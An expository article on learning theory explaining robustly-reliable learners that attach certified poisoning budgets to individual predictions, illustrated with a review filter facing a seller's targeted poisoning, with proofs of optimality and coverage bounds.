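# Learners that certify individual predictions against data poisoning

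## What a guarantee for a single prediction promises

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and most classifiers learn to do so from labelled examples. A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, and a review filter learns from reviews marked fake or genuine. Data poisoning means corrupting those examples so that the classifier later makes mistakes the attacker has chosen. It is a worry wherever the public supplies the training data, because anyone who can post a review or open an account can add to that data.

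A robustly-reliable learner attaches a number to each prediction. The prediction is guaranteed to be correct if an attacker has corrupted up to that fraction of the training data. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea at COLT, the main conference on learning theory. Most knowledge about these learners comes from proofs, so the proofs come first below, followed by experiments and observed attacks.

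### One product, one mistake

An instance-targeted attack uses all its poisoned data to try to cause an error on one test input known to the attacker. For example, a seller might want fake praise for one kettle to get past a marketplace's review filter. The seller doesn't care how the filter treats other products, so they use every fake account and planted review to try to make the retrained filter label that praise genuine.

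Recommendation engines have the same problem. Balcan and colleagues point out that a company that relies on one to advertise its product has a financial reason to push that product up or to harm a specific competitor. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the usual method, in which attackers inject a group of fake user profiles into the training data. Attackers may not need many profiles. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) got a noticeable effect on public data sets with fake accounts equal to 0.05% of users, or 500 accounts on a platform of a million.

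A low average error does not protect against this. If the filter is wrong on 1% of 100,000 reviews and the seller flips the verdict on one more, the error rate rises to only 1.001%, which nobody checking overall accuracy will notice. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi and Huang, 2018) describes an attack that used correctly labelled images to control how an image classifier labelled one chosen test image, without degrading its overall performance. One planted image was enough when the victim reused an already trained network, and about 50 were enough when the victim trained the whole network. For recommender systems, *Spattack* (2025) describes attacks that promote one item as typically stealthier than attacks that degrade recommendations overall.

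The older theory of poisoning does little to protect a single prediction. In the malicious noise model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, the adversary tries to raise the learner's overall error rate, and the theorems bound that rate. An average over inputs is a sensible measure when inputs arrive at random, but here the attacker picks the input. The learner has no information about which input that is, and the attacker may corrupt the data differently for each one, so a useful guarantee has to hold against all of these attacks at once.

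### The definition

Let S be the clean sample, a list of m examples, each consisting of an input x and a label, 0 or 1. The learner sees only S', which is S after the attacker's changes. The true labelling function h* gives every input its correct label, and all the labels in S agree with it. The learner also starts from a hypothesis class H, the set of labelling functions it considers possible. For example, H might contain every rule that draws a straight line through the data and labels the two sides differently. A problem is realizable if h* is in H, meaning that some function in H labels all the uncorrupted data correctly.

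The corruption budget is the largest fraction η of the examples that the attacker may corrupt, or the largest number b = ηm. Balcan and colleagues let the attacker choose which examples to replace and change both the input and the label. They measure the damage by

d(S, S') = 1 − |S ∩ S'| / m,

which is the fraction of examples that differ between the two samples. With 10,000 examples and η = 0.01, the attacker can replace any 100 of them. Not every paper counts in the same way. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, let the attacker add up to b examples to S but not delete any.

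For each input the learner outputs a pair (y, η), a label and a budget. In words, the label y is correct if the true function is in H and the attacker has corrupted at most a fraction η of the training data. In symbols, write L for the function that the learner produces from S'. The learner is robustly-reliable for S' if, for every input x, every h* in H and every clean sample S with labels from h*,

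L(x) = (y, η) and d(S, S') ≤ η together imply y = h*(x).

The word "every" makes this demanding. The learner receives only S', not S or h*, so the implication must hold for all the clean samples and true functions that could have led to S'. An attack aimed at x is one way to get from S to S', so the definition covers targeted attacks without a separate condition for them. It also does not involve probability, so a certificate can be valid even if the clean data are not a random sample. Blum and Saless note, however, that randomness is relevant to how large a share of inputs will get a certificate.

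Back to the kettle. Suppose the filter has trained on 10,000 reviews and outputs (fake, 0.01) for one of the seller's. If the seller corrupted 80 examples, the review is fake, full stop. If the seller corrupted 150, the output guarantees nothing, though the label may well still be right. Two events void the guarantee:

- the true function h* lies outside H;
- the attacker has corrupted more than a fraction η of the training data.

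The learner cannot rule out either of these. The user has to estimate how much of the data an attacker could have reached and compare that with η. If even the best function in H is wrong on 5% of S', then either at least 5% of the examples are corrupt or H does not contain the true function. But a perfect fit is not reassuring, because an attacker can arrange the data so that some wrong function in H fits it exactly.

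The learner provides a correctness certificate, which is stronger than the stability certificates of *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021). Those guarantee only that the attacker could not have changed the prediction.

The same idea works for predicted numbers. *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (Blum and Nguyen, 2026) certifies a range of values, since certifying one exact number is practically impossible. In its smallest example, H contains the functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and there are three data points with values 10, −10 and 0, at most one of which is corrupt. The test input is at distance 1 from both the 10 and the −10, and at distance 10 from the 0. The 10 and the −10 are too close together for any function in H to fit both, so one of them must be corrupt. The true value at the test input is therefore either between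 9 and 10 or between −10 and −9, and the data don't determine which.

### Why abstaining is not enough

A learner can satisfy the definition without learning anything by outputting η = −1 for every input. The distance between two samples is never negative, so the condition d(S, S') ≤ η never holds and the guarantee is never false. These papers use a negative budget to represent abstention. Blum and Saless use the same convention when they describe the output as a label together with a number of corrupted points.

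So it is easy to be reliable, and the interesting question is how many inputs a learner can certify, and at what budget. A seller who stays within the budget cannot get a robustly-reliable learner to certify a wrong label for the kettle's reviews, but may be able to make it abstain on them. That could be nearly as good for the seller if the marketplace publishes whatever the filter does not confidently reject. Balcan and colleagues therefore count an input as safe at level η only if the learner gives it a guarantee of at least η under every S' that an attacker with budget η could produce from S. Those inputs make up the certified region.

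### Answering only where the candidates agree

Learners that abstain to avoid errors are older than most research on poisoning. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, studied programs with three possible outputs, "Yes", "No" and "I don't know". They called a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces never gives a wrong "Yes" or "No". A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this requirement, so they added a second one, usefulness, which requires that with probability at least 1 − δ, the program outputs "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of inputs. One of their examples was the tax rule for who counts as a dependent. They accepted that the program might fail to classify a taxpayer's underage great-great-great-granddaughter with all the generations in between deceased, as long as it didn't misclassify her.

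Their learner built up a complicated concept in stages, each relying on the earlier ones, so an undetected early mistake could spoil later stages. At each stage it kept a list of all the candidate formulas consistent with the examples so far. The true formula was always on the list, so any answer that every formula agreed on had to be right, but when the formulas disagreed, the learner could not determine the answer.

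The general version uses the agreement region of a set of functions, which consists of the inputs on which every function in the set predicts the same label. All other inputs form the disagreement region. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) worked out the theory for clean data under the name of perfect learning, which later papers also call perfect selective classification. Its learner takes all the functions in H that make no mistakes on the sample, answers on the agreement region of that set, and abstains elsewhere. The paper proved that no learner guaranteed never to err can answer on more inputs, because for any input outside the agreement region, two functions that fit the data perfectly predict different labels, and either could be the true one.

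Ordinary learning gets by with much less. The standard recipe is empirical risk minimization (ERM): choose the function in H with the fewest errors on the data. Theorists call a procedure that does this for any given data set an ERM oracle. How much data the recipe needs depends on the VC dimension v, the size of the largest set of points that H can label in every possible way. Take rules of the form "fake if the score is at least t". They can label a single point either way, but given two points they can never label the lower one fake and the higher one genuine, so v = 1. For straight lines in the plane, v = 3. A classical theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis puts the error rate of any function in H that fits m clean examples perfectly at no more than

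(2/m) · [v ln(2em/v) + ln(2/δ)]

with probability at least 1 − δ. For lines in the plane, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 0.7%.

One might hope that a class this easy to learn would also let a never-wrong learner answer on nearly everything. When H is finite, that is roughly what happens. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that the share of inputs answered is then at least

1 − (1/m) · [|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)],

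again with probability at least 1 − δ, so 100 candidate functions and 10,000 examples give more than 99%. (The size of H enters this bound directly, where the corresponding bounds for ordinary learning have only its logarithm.)

For straight lines, the share of inputs on which a learner can guarantee its prediction can be zero. In the counterexample, the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge toward each other, one for each label, with the true line passing between them. Because the arcs bulge, each unseen input can be separated from the rest of its arc by a line that still labels every sample point correctly. The lines that fit the sample therefore give different labels to every unseen input, however large the sample is, and a learner that must never be wrong has to abstain on essentially everything. By contrast, ERM on 10,000 of these points would almost certainly be wrong less than 1% of the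 time.

The arcs are a worst case, and El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that lines allow a guaranteed share of answers when the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. But the difficulty arises in other cases too. *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) notes that learning without errors from labels alone often takes infeasibly many examples, or infinitely many. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) proves that no finite number of label requests is enough for linear rules on inputs spread evenly around a circle. It also notes that variants of Rivest and Sloan's idea appear under names such as KWIK learning and confident learning.

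All of that assumes clean data, and one corrupted example can break the method. Suppose the review filter uses a single suspicion score, H contains the threshold rules, and the true threshold is 8. The clean sample has genuine reviews with scores up to 4 and fake ones with scores from 9 upward. Every threshold between 4 and 9 fits, and these thresholds disagree about a review with score 7, so the learner abstains on it. Now the attacker replaces one example far from the boundary with a review that has score 6 and the label "fake". The thresholds that still fit lie between 4 and 6, and all of them label the review with score 7 as fake. The planted example has ruled out the true threshold, under which that review is genuine, so the learner now gives a confident wrong answer where it used to abstain.

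The output (fake, 0) would still be a valid certificate for that review, since it guarantees the label only if nobody has tampered with the data. To certify a label at a higher budget, the learner has to keep the true rule among its candidates even after an attack. Balcan and colleagues do this by keeping every function in H that is wrong on at most a fraction η of S'. The learner that predicts only where all of these functions agree is optimal.

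## The exact limit for any training set

How much tampering a prediction can withstand depends on how poorly the functions that disagree with it fit the training data. Suppose every function in H that labels a certain review genuine misclassifies at least 20 training examples. The true function makes no mistakes on clean data, so if it is one of those functions, at least 20 examples must have been corrupted. If the attacker could have corrupted at most 19, the true function must label the review fake.

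Balcan and colleagues based their optimal learner on this argument, and their proofs hold for every training set, as long as h* is in H.

### The optimal learner

At budget η, the learner keeps H_η(S'), the set of functions in H with an error rate of at most η on S'. As η increases, this set can only grow, so its agreement region can only shrink. For an input x, the learner raises η until two functions in the set disagree on x. It then outputs the last η at which all functions in the set agreed, and their shared label. If the best-fitting functions in H already disagree on x, the learner abstains.

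To see that this learner is reliable, suppose it outputs (y, η) and the attacker corrupted at most a fraction η of the examples. The true function h* labels all of S correctly, so in S' it can be wrong only on examples that the attacker changed. These make up at most a fraction η of S', so h* belongs to H_η(S'). Every function in that set gives x the label y, so h*(x) = y.

The review filter example now has m = 100 training reviews, numbered 1 to 100 in order of suspicion score. H contains the threshold rules. The true threshold lies between reviews 40 and 41, so in the clean data the first 40 reviews are genuine and the other 60 are fake. The seller's new kettle review scores between reviews 60 and 61, so it is fake, and 20 training reviews lie between it and the true threshold.

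A threshold rule can call the kettle review genuine only if its threshold lies above that review's score. Any such rule also calls reviews 41 to 60 genuine, so it makes at least 20 mistakes on the clean data. Every rule with at most 19 mistakes therefore calls the kettle review fake, but some rule with 20 mistakes calls it genuine. On clean data the learner outputs (fake, 0.19), where 0.19 corresponds to a budget of 19 corrupted reviews.

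### Two training runs per prediction

H is often infinite, so a program can't list the functions in H_η(S') and check whether they agree. But it needs only two numbers. For each label y, let ε_y be the lowest error rate on S' of any function in H that gives x the label y. An ERM oracle finds the lowest error rate over all of H, and it can't be restricted to functions that, say, call this review genuine. Balcan and colleagues solve this by adding m + 1 copies of x, all with the label y, to the training data. A function that gives x the other label now makes at least m + 1 mistakes, while a function that gives x the label y makes at most m. The oracle therefore returns the function with the fewest mistakes on S' among those that give x the label y.

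The whole computation is:

1. Run the oracle on S' plus m + 1 copies of (x, 0), and record the error rate of the result on S' as ε₀.
2. Do the same with m + 1 copies of (x, 1) to get ε₁.
3. If ε₀ = ε₁, abstain. Otherwise output the label with the smaller error, and the budget η = max(ε₀, ε₁) − 1/m.

The subtraction is there because error rates on m examples go up in steps of 1/m. At a budget equal to the larger error, a function with the other label joins the set and the agreement ends, so the last safe value is one step lower. For the kettle review, 101 extra copies with the label "fake" lead the oracle to a threshold between reviews 40 and 41, with no mistakes. With 101 copies labelled "genuine", it has to move the threshold above the kettle review and accept 20 mistakes. The budget is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. (If no function in H gives x one of the labels, the oracle can't return one. The other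 label is then right no matter what the attacker did, provided that h* is in H.)

This method is efficient only in that it makes few calls to the oracle. Blum and Saless point out that it amounts to retraining the classifier for every test point. One of the two runs can be shared across test points, because a single ordinary run on S' gives the smaller error and its label. Each prediction still needs one new training run, so a marketplace with 100,000 reviews to check would need 100,000 new runs.

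The oracle can also be too hard to compute. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied the smallest number of training labels that someone has to change before a linear classifier can fit all the labels and also give the test point a chosen label. This is the 20 in the kettle example, though they note that some researchers report one less, which would be the 19. They proved that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm.

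The proof starts from the known hard problem of finding the smallest set of nodes in a network that touches every link. It turns each node into a training example with a negative label and each link into one with a positive label. The test point is placed so that, to change its prediction, an attacker must flip, for every link, the label of that link or of one of its two nodes. The minimum number of flips equals the size of the smallest such set of nodes, so a fast way to find that minimum would also solve the network problem.

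In practice, people train linear classifiers by minimizing an easier substitute for the number of mistakes. Gupta and colleagues combined this kind of training with the same m + 1 copies. The rule it finds may make more mistakes than necessary, so its count is only an upper bound on the fewest mistakes a dissenting rule can make, and a certificate needs a lower bound. If the best dissenting rule makes 20 mistakes and training finds one that makes 35, a learner that uses the second count will certify a budget of 34 when only 19 is justified.

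A valid certificate needs a lower bound, which Gupta and colleagues got by splitting the data into small parts, finding the exact answer for each part, and adding the answers up. No single rule can do better on a part than the best rule for that part, so the total never exceeds the true number. The upper and lower bounds can be far apart. On a census data set with 80,136 training examples, the upper bound averaged about 2,542 label changes and the lower bound about 87. The lower bound was zero, and so certified nothing, for at least half of the test points in that data set.

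### What an attacker can take away

The budget of 19 was for clean data, and a seller who corrupts some of the reviews may be able to reduce it. Balcan and colleagues determined exactly which inputs are in the certified region, where no attacker with budget η can push the guarantee below η:

certified region at η = agreement region of {h in H : h differs from h* on at most a fraction 2η of S}.

At η = 0, this is the region El-Yaniv and Wiener had found for clean data. For larger η, the equation combines two claims, each with a short proof.

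The optimal learner certifies every input in this agreement region. Take any S' that the attacker can produce from S, and any function h in H_η(S'). This h is wrong on at most ηm examples of S'. At most ηm examples differ between S' and S, so h is wrong on at most 2ηm examples of S. The labels in S come from h*, so h differs from h* on at most a fraction 2η of S. If all functions within this distance of h* agree on x, then so do all the functions in H_η(S'), and the learner issues a budget of at least η.

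The negative claim is that no robustly-reliable learner can certify any other input. Suppose x lies outside the agreement region. Then some function h' in H differs from h* on at most 2ηm examples of S and also gives x a different label. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Find the examples in S on which h' and h* differ.
2. Relabel half of them according to h', which takes at most ηm changes, and leave everything else alone.
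3. Hand the result to the learner.

The learner now has two possible explanations for S', each requiring at most ηm corruptions. Perhaps h* is the true function and an attacker relabelled one half of the disputed examples, or perhaps h' is the true function and an attacker relabelled the other half. Whichever of h*(x) and h'(x) the learner certifies at level η, it is wrong if the other function is the true one. A learner that is reliable in both cases has to issue a budget below η or abstain.

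Balcan and colleagues assume for convenience that the number of disputed examples is even. An odd number makes no difference if ηm is a whole number, because the attacker can split the examples as evenly as possible and both parts still fit the budget.

For the kettle review, h* has its threshold between reviews 40 and 41, and h' has its threshold just above the kettle review. They differ on reviews 41 to 60. The seller relabels reviews 51 to 60 as genuine, so the learner receives ten reviews labeled fake (41 to 50) and then ten labeled genuine, all below the kettle review. Either the true threshold is at 40 and someone changed reviews 51 to 60 from fake to genuine, or the true threshold is above the kettle review and someone changed reviews 41 to 50 from genuine to fake. Both explanations require ten changes, and the filter can't distinguish them.

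More computing power or a better algorithm would not remove this limit, because it comes from the data. The attack changes only labels, although the model also allows the attacker to rewrite inputs. An attacker who can only relabel examples therefore shrinks the certified region as much as one who can replace them entirely.

A learner that always answers faces the same ambiguity, and its answer is wrong in one of the two worlds. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves that the best error rate such a learner can achieve against the same replacement attacker, who knows the test point, is within a constant factor of vη, where v is the VC dimension. Random choices hidden from the attacker don't improve on this. The paper's learner can also attach a number to most of its predictions, but the number certifies only stability.

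### The budget issued and the budget assured

The kettle review gets a budget of 19 on clean data, but ten label changes are enough to make the learner abstain. The table shows the seller's attack stage by stage. The middle columns give the fewest mistakes possible on S' for threshold rules that label the kettle review fake and for those that label it genuine.

| Reviews relabelled as genuine | Corruptions | Fewest mistakes, calling it fake | Fewest mistakes, calling it genuine | Output |
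|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 20 | fake, 0.19 |
| 56 to 60 | 5 | 5 | 15 | fake, 0.14 |
| 52 to 60 | 9 | 9 | 11 | fake, 0.10 |
| 51 to 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 | abstain |
| 51 to 61 | 11 | 11 | 10 | genuine, 0.10 |

Until the two rules tie, each change narrows the gap between them by two mistakes, because it adds one to the true rule and removes one from its rival. This is why η is multiplied by 2 in 2η. With nine corruptions of any kind, the true rule makes at most 9 mistakes and every dissenting rule makes at least 11, so the learner issues a budget of at least 10. With ten corruptions, the seller can force a tie, so the kettle review is in the certified region only for budgets up to 9.

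Whether there is a complete tie depends on which reviews the seller relabels. If the seller relabels reviews 41 to 50 instead, a threshold between 50 and 51 fits the data perfectly, and the learner outputs (fake, 0.09). This output still breaks the guarantee at level 0.10, which is enough for the impossibility proof.

In the last row, the learner gives the wrong label with a budget of 10. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers at most 10 changes, because the seller made 11. The row also shows how little slack some certificates have. Every threshold rule makes at least 10 mistakes on this data, so if H contains the true function, someone has corrupted at least 10 reviews. The guarantee therefore applies only if the number of corrupted reviews is exactly 10.

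A user who already has a prediction needs the issued budget, here 19, and can rely on it in full, whatever another attack might have done. A marketplace deciding whether to deploy the filter would want the assured budget, here 9, which is the most tampering a prediction can face while still being certain to come with a guarantee that covers it. In general, if the closest dissenting function differs from h* on D clean examples, the learner issues a budget of D − 1 on clean data, and the assured budget is the largest whole number below D/2.

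A user cannot compute D from the observed data, because it depends on the clean sample and the true function. Balcan and colleagues therefore give a weaker test that uses only S'. If the attacker corrupted at most a fraction η, and all the functions with error at most 3η on S' agree on x, then x is in the certified region at η. This works because a function that differs from h* on at most a fraction 2η of S is wrong on at most 3η of S'. For the kettle review on clean data, six corruptions pass this test because 3 × 6 = 18 is below 20, and seven fail it. The learner issues 19 for this review, the assured budget is 9, and a user who sees only the data can confirm 6.

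Balcan and colleagues suggest using this test in federated learning, where many computers each hold part of the training data. An attacker who controls some of them may also be able to trigger retraining at any time, which would give the attacker repeated chances to make the system abstain. If the test shows that too few inputs would keep their guarantees, the operator can collect more data or add security before deploying the system.

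### Attackers who can only add data

Much of the harm in the replacement attack comes from removing evidence. A seller who can post reviews but can't alter anyone else's has less power. This is the attacker in the model of Blum and Saless, with a budget of b added examples. Their theorem limits the complexity of the functions under consideration, but if all threshold rules count as equally complex it becomes

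certified region at b = agreement region of {h in H : h is wrong on at most b examples of S}.

When the attacker adds examples instead of replacing them, the radius is b rather than 2b. All rules that label the kettle review genuine are wrong on reviews 41 to 60, whatever the seller adds. If the seller adds at most 19 reviews, the true rule makes at most 19 mistakes, while those rules still make at least 20 each. The prediction for the kettle review is therefore safe against up to 19 added reviews, so the issued budget and the assured budget are the same.

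Blum and Saless remark that the attacker's best strategy against the certified region is to add nothing. The learner has to consider every function with at most b mistakes, and extra examples can only increase a function's mistakes, so they can only remove functions from the set. At b = 20, some function within the mistake limit on the clean data gives the kettle review a different label, so the learner can't certify the review at that level even if the seller adds no examples.

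For learners that compare functions by counting mistakes, an attacker can get the effect of one replacement with two additions. Adding the same input once with each label gives every function exactly one more mistake, which leaves the comparison unchanged. The attacker can therefore cancel an existing example by adding a copy with the opposite label, and then add the new example. The ten label changes that force a tie on the kettle review become 20 additions, one more than the 19 its prediction can withstand.

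Older results on average error show the same gap. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares an adversary who chooses which examples to corrupt with one who controls a random share of them. For learners that make no random choices, and for any class that meets mild conditions, the best achievable error is 2η against the adversary who chooses and η/(1 − η) against the adversary with a random share. The second expression also fits the add-only attacker, because if b additions to m clean examples make up a fraction η of the enlarged sample, then b/m = η/(1 − η). For example, 20 additions to 100 reviews are a sixth of the new total, so η/(1 − η) is 0.20, the same as 20/100.

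Blanc and colleagues proved that the two adversaries are essentially equivalent for fast algorithms that must work on every distribution of inputs. If the distribution is fixed, the corruption rates that fast algorithms can tolerate under the two adversaries may differ by an arbitrarily large factor, assuming that one-way functions, a standard cryptographic building block, exist. For algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, as in the cancelling argument, they proved that the factor is at most two, up to small losses in accuracy.

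### What the theorems leave open

The share of inputs that fall inside the certified region depends on the distribution of inputs, even when the region is known exactly. In the threshold example with η = 0.10, an input is outside the region if at most 20 training reviews lie between it and the true threshold, which means its score is strictly between those of review 20 and review 61. Next month, a small share of reviews or nearly all of them could have scores in that range. For general classes, the disagreement coefficient helps to bound this share, but it also depends on the distribution of inputs.

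The region can also be empty or nearly empty. If H contains every possible labelling function, then for any input outside the training data, some function agrees with h* on all of S but gives that input the opposite label, so the learner has to abstain. For this reason, Blum and Saless call the definition vacuous for highly flexible classes. The theorem is still exact for these classes, but it shows only that the learner can certify almost nothing.

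None of these results can establish that h* is in H, either. Suppose reviews in a narrow band of scores between reviews 60 and 61 are genuine, perhaps because an honest customer writes in an unusual style. No training review falls in the band, so a threshold rule fits the clean data perfectly. For a review in the band, the learner outputs (fake, 0.19), which is wrong even though nobody has corrupted the data. No check on the training data could have revealed this, because a true threshold rule would have produced the same data.

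Targeted attacks also do more damage to learners that always answer if no function in H fits the clean data. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the lowest achievable excess error, meaning error above that of the best function in H, is then of order √(vη), compared with vη when some function fits. For threshold rules with one corrupted example in 10,000, this raises the excess error from roughly 0.01% to 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The learner must also make random choices to reach 1%, because a targeted attacker can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100% in the worst case.

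## How much of the input space can be certified

A marketplace choosing a review filter wants to know what share of next month's reviews will come with a guarantee. The exact limit alone doesn't give this share, because the limit depends on the clean sample S, which the marketplace never sees. But if the clean examples and next month's reviews are random draws from the same distribution, nearly all large samples lead to nearly the same certified region, so we can define its coverage as the probability that a random new input falls inside it.

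### From one sample to the distribution

At budget η, the certified region contains the inputs on which all functions within distance 2η of h* agree. The distance between two functions here is the fraction of S on which they differ. The corresponding distance for the distribution is the probability that they differ on a random new input.

By a standard uniform convergence result, if m is at least of order (v + ln(1/δ))/ε², then with probability at least 1 − δ the two distances from h* are within ε of each other for every function in H at once. The bound has to cover all of H at once because the function that prevents a certificate may depend on both the sample and the test input.

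Write A(r) for the agreement region of all functions in H that differ from h* with probability at most r. Every function within 2η of h* on the sample is within 2η + ε on the distribution, and every function within 2η − ε on the distribution is within 2η on the sample. A larger set of functions has a smaller agreement region, so

A(2η + ε) ⊆ certified region at η ⊆ A(2η − ε).

Balcan and colleagues prove the left side for their optimal learner and the right side for every robustly-reliable learner. The radii on the two sides differ only by 2ε, which shrinks with more data, though halving ε takes about four times as many examples. The 2η does not shrink with more data if the attacker still controls the same fraction of it.

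### The disagreement coefficient

To get a coverage figure, one needs to know how much probability lies outside A(r). The disagreement coefficient bounds it in proportion to r:

θ = sup over r > r₀ of Pr[x ∉ A(r)] / r.

The cutoff r₀ excludes radii too small to matter, and here it can be 2η. Steve Hanneke introduced the coefficient in 2007 to study active learning, in which a learner chooses which labels to request. By definition, the probability outside A(r) is at most θr. Setting r = 2η + ε gives

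coverage ≥ 1 − θ(2η + ε).

*Rates of convergence in active learning* (Hanneke, 2011) works out θ for several simple classes. If suspicion scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a threshold rule that differs from the true rule on at most a share r of reviews has its threshold within r of the true threshold, on either side. Such rules therefore disagree on an interval of length 2r, so θ = 2. Coverage is then at least 1 − 4η − 2ε, or about 80% if the attacker controls 5% of a large sample.

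For thresholds this figure is nearly exact, because the disagreement region has probability 2r. It also matches the example with 100 reviews, where the uncertified range at η = 0.10 contained about 40% of the sample.

### Linear rules in many dimensions

Suppose the inputs have d coordinates and are spread evenly over a ball, and H contains the linear rules whose boundary passes through the centre. Hanneke shows that θ is then between (π/4)√d and π√d. Balcan and colleagues use the upper value in an example with d = 9, 1% of the data poisoned and ε = 0.1%. The bound is 1 − 3π × 0.021, so the learner certifies just over 80% of inputs.

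Ignoring constant factors, that example requires (v + ln(1/δ))/ε² data points, which is 12 million for v = 9 and δ = 0.05. A sharper form of uniform convergence, which Balcan and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, reduces this to roughly 700,000 because sampling error is smaller for functions that rarely differ from h*.

With 1,000 coordinates, π√d is about 99. Multiplying this by 0.021 gives more than 2, so the lower bound on coverage is negative and guarantees nothing. The bound becomes useful again only when η falls to about 0.1%.

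The geometry behind the √d also gives the true coverage. Two of these rules disagree on a share of inputs equal to the angle between their boundaries divided by π. With η = 1%, the rules within 2η of the true one are those tilted by up to 3.6 degrees, and they disagree with one another about every input within 3.6 degrees of the true boundary. Few inputs are that close in 9 dimensions, but nearly all are in 1,000 dimensions, where a typical input is only about 2 degrees from any given boundary. The table compares the bound with the coverage calculated from these angles, taking ε to be a tenth of η.

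| Coordinates d | Poisoned fraction η | Lower bound 1 − π√d(2η + ε) | Actual coverage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 1% | 80% | 86–87% |
| 100 | 1% | 34% | 51–55% |
| 250 | 1% | none | 30–35% |
| 1,000 | 1% | none | 4–6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 79% | 83–85% |

At 250 coordinates the bound is empty, yet the learner can still certify about a third of inputs. So an empty bound is no proof of poor coverage. At 1,000 coordinates and η = 1% coverage really is poor, but what establishes this is the upper limit A(2η − ε), which no learner can beat. (The last row also needs about a billion examples, even with the sharper formula.)

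### Other classes and other distributions

The coefficient can depend heavily on the true function. Suppose a review is fake if its score falls between a and b, with scores again spread evenly from 0 to 1. Hanneke shows that θ is then the larger of 4 and 1/(b − a). If half of all reviews are fake, θ = 4 and coverage is at least about 1 − 8η.

If 1.5% of reviews are fake and the attacker controls 1% of the data, coverage is zero. A rule that calls only a tiny interval of scores fake, anywhere on the scale, differs from the true rule on slightly more than 1.5% of reviews. That is within the radius of 2%, so for every review some candidate rule gives the opposite label. An attacker who controls nearly as much data as the rarer category contains can therefore block every certificate, including those for reviews whose scores are far from those of the fake ones.

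Rectangles extend intervals to d coordinates. For rectangles that contain at least a share λ of the inputs, *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2014) proves that θ is at most 128(d/λ) ln(160d) when the coordinates are independent and continuous. With d = 1 and λ = 1/2, this bound is about 1,300, whereas Hanneke's calculation for intervals gives 4. The bound is useful for seeing how θ grows with d, but its constants are far too loose for estimating coverage.

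For linear rules on a mixture of Gaussian distributions, Wiener and colleagues bound θ by a power of log(1/r₀), times a constant that they don't compute. They also cite a result for any distribution with a density, meaning that the inputs don't concentrate on a curve or other thin set. For these distributions, the disagreement region for linear rules shrinks to nothing as the radius goes to zero, so coverage approaches 100% as η and ε go to zero, though possibly very slowly. This doesn't contradict the example in which a never-wrong linear learner had to abstain everywhere, because the inputs there lie on two arcs and their distribution has no density.

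Until recently, no explicit value of θ was known for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. In *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026) proved that θ is of order (ln n)^k for trees of depth at most k on n data points. They assumed that the points fill a regular grid and that no path through the tree tests the same coordinate twice. For a million points and depth 3, (ln n)^k is about 2,600, so if the hidden constant were 1, the bound would guarantee no coverage unless η was below about 0.02%.

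Both assumptions matter. If trees have depth 2 or more and their paths may repeat a coordinate, θ is at least of order n^(1/d). If the points lie along a diagonal instead of filling a grid, θ can reach n. A tree can then isolate any single point and flip its label, so even a radius of 1/n puts every point in the disagreement region.

Some classes have a coverage bound that holds for every distribution. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) uses the star number s to identify these classes. The star number is the size of the largest set of points for which H contains a function h₀ and, for each point in the set, another function that differs from h₀ on that point and agrees with it on the others. The largest possible θ, over all distributions and all true functions in H, is the smaller of s and 1/r₀.

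Threshold rules have star number s = 2, so their coverage of 1 − 4η doesn't depend on the scores being evenly spread. Intervals, rectangles, and linear rules in two or more dimensions have an infinite star number, so their coverage bound is vacuous without an assumption about the distribution. If each interval must span at least a tenth of the scale, however, s is at most 22, and coverage is at least 54% under any distribution when η = 1% and ε = 0.1%.

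For the other classes, someone has to assume a distribution, and a moderate error in it can greatly reduce the guaranteed coverage. Hanneke notes that if the assumed probability of every set of inputs is within a factor of 2 of the true one, the coefficients may differ by a factor of 4. In the example with d = 9, that would cut the guaranteed coverage from 80% to 21%.

### Letting the guarantee fail occasionally

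So far the learner has had to be reliable for every possible clean sample. One might hope to certify many more inputs by accepting a small chance γ that the clean sample is a misleading one, on which some certificates may be wrong. Balcan and colleagues prove that this gains very little. With a sample of order ln(1/δ)/ε², the expected coverage of such a learner is at most

Pr[x ∈ A(2η − ε)] + 2γ + δ.

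The proof reuses the attack that relabels half of the disputed examples. Take an input x outside A(2η − ε), and a function h' that is close to h* but gives x the other label. Draw the training inputs at random and label them once with h* and once with h'. Three things could go wrong for the attacker:

- the learner's guarantee fails on the sample labelled by h*, with probability at most γ;
- it fails on the sample labelled by h', again with probability at most γ;
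- h' and h* differ on more than a fraction 2η of the sample, with probability at most δ.

Otherwise the attacker can produce the same corrupted sample from either labelling, and the learner can't certify x at level η. Each such x is therefore certifiable with probability at most 2γ + δ, and averaging over inputs gives the theorem. The VC dimension doesn't appear in the sample size because the argument compares only one pair of functions for each x.

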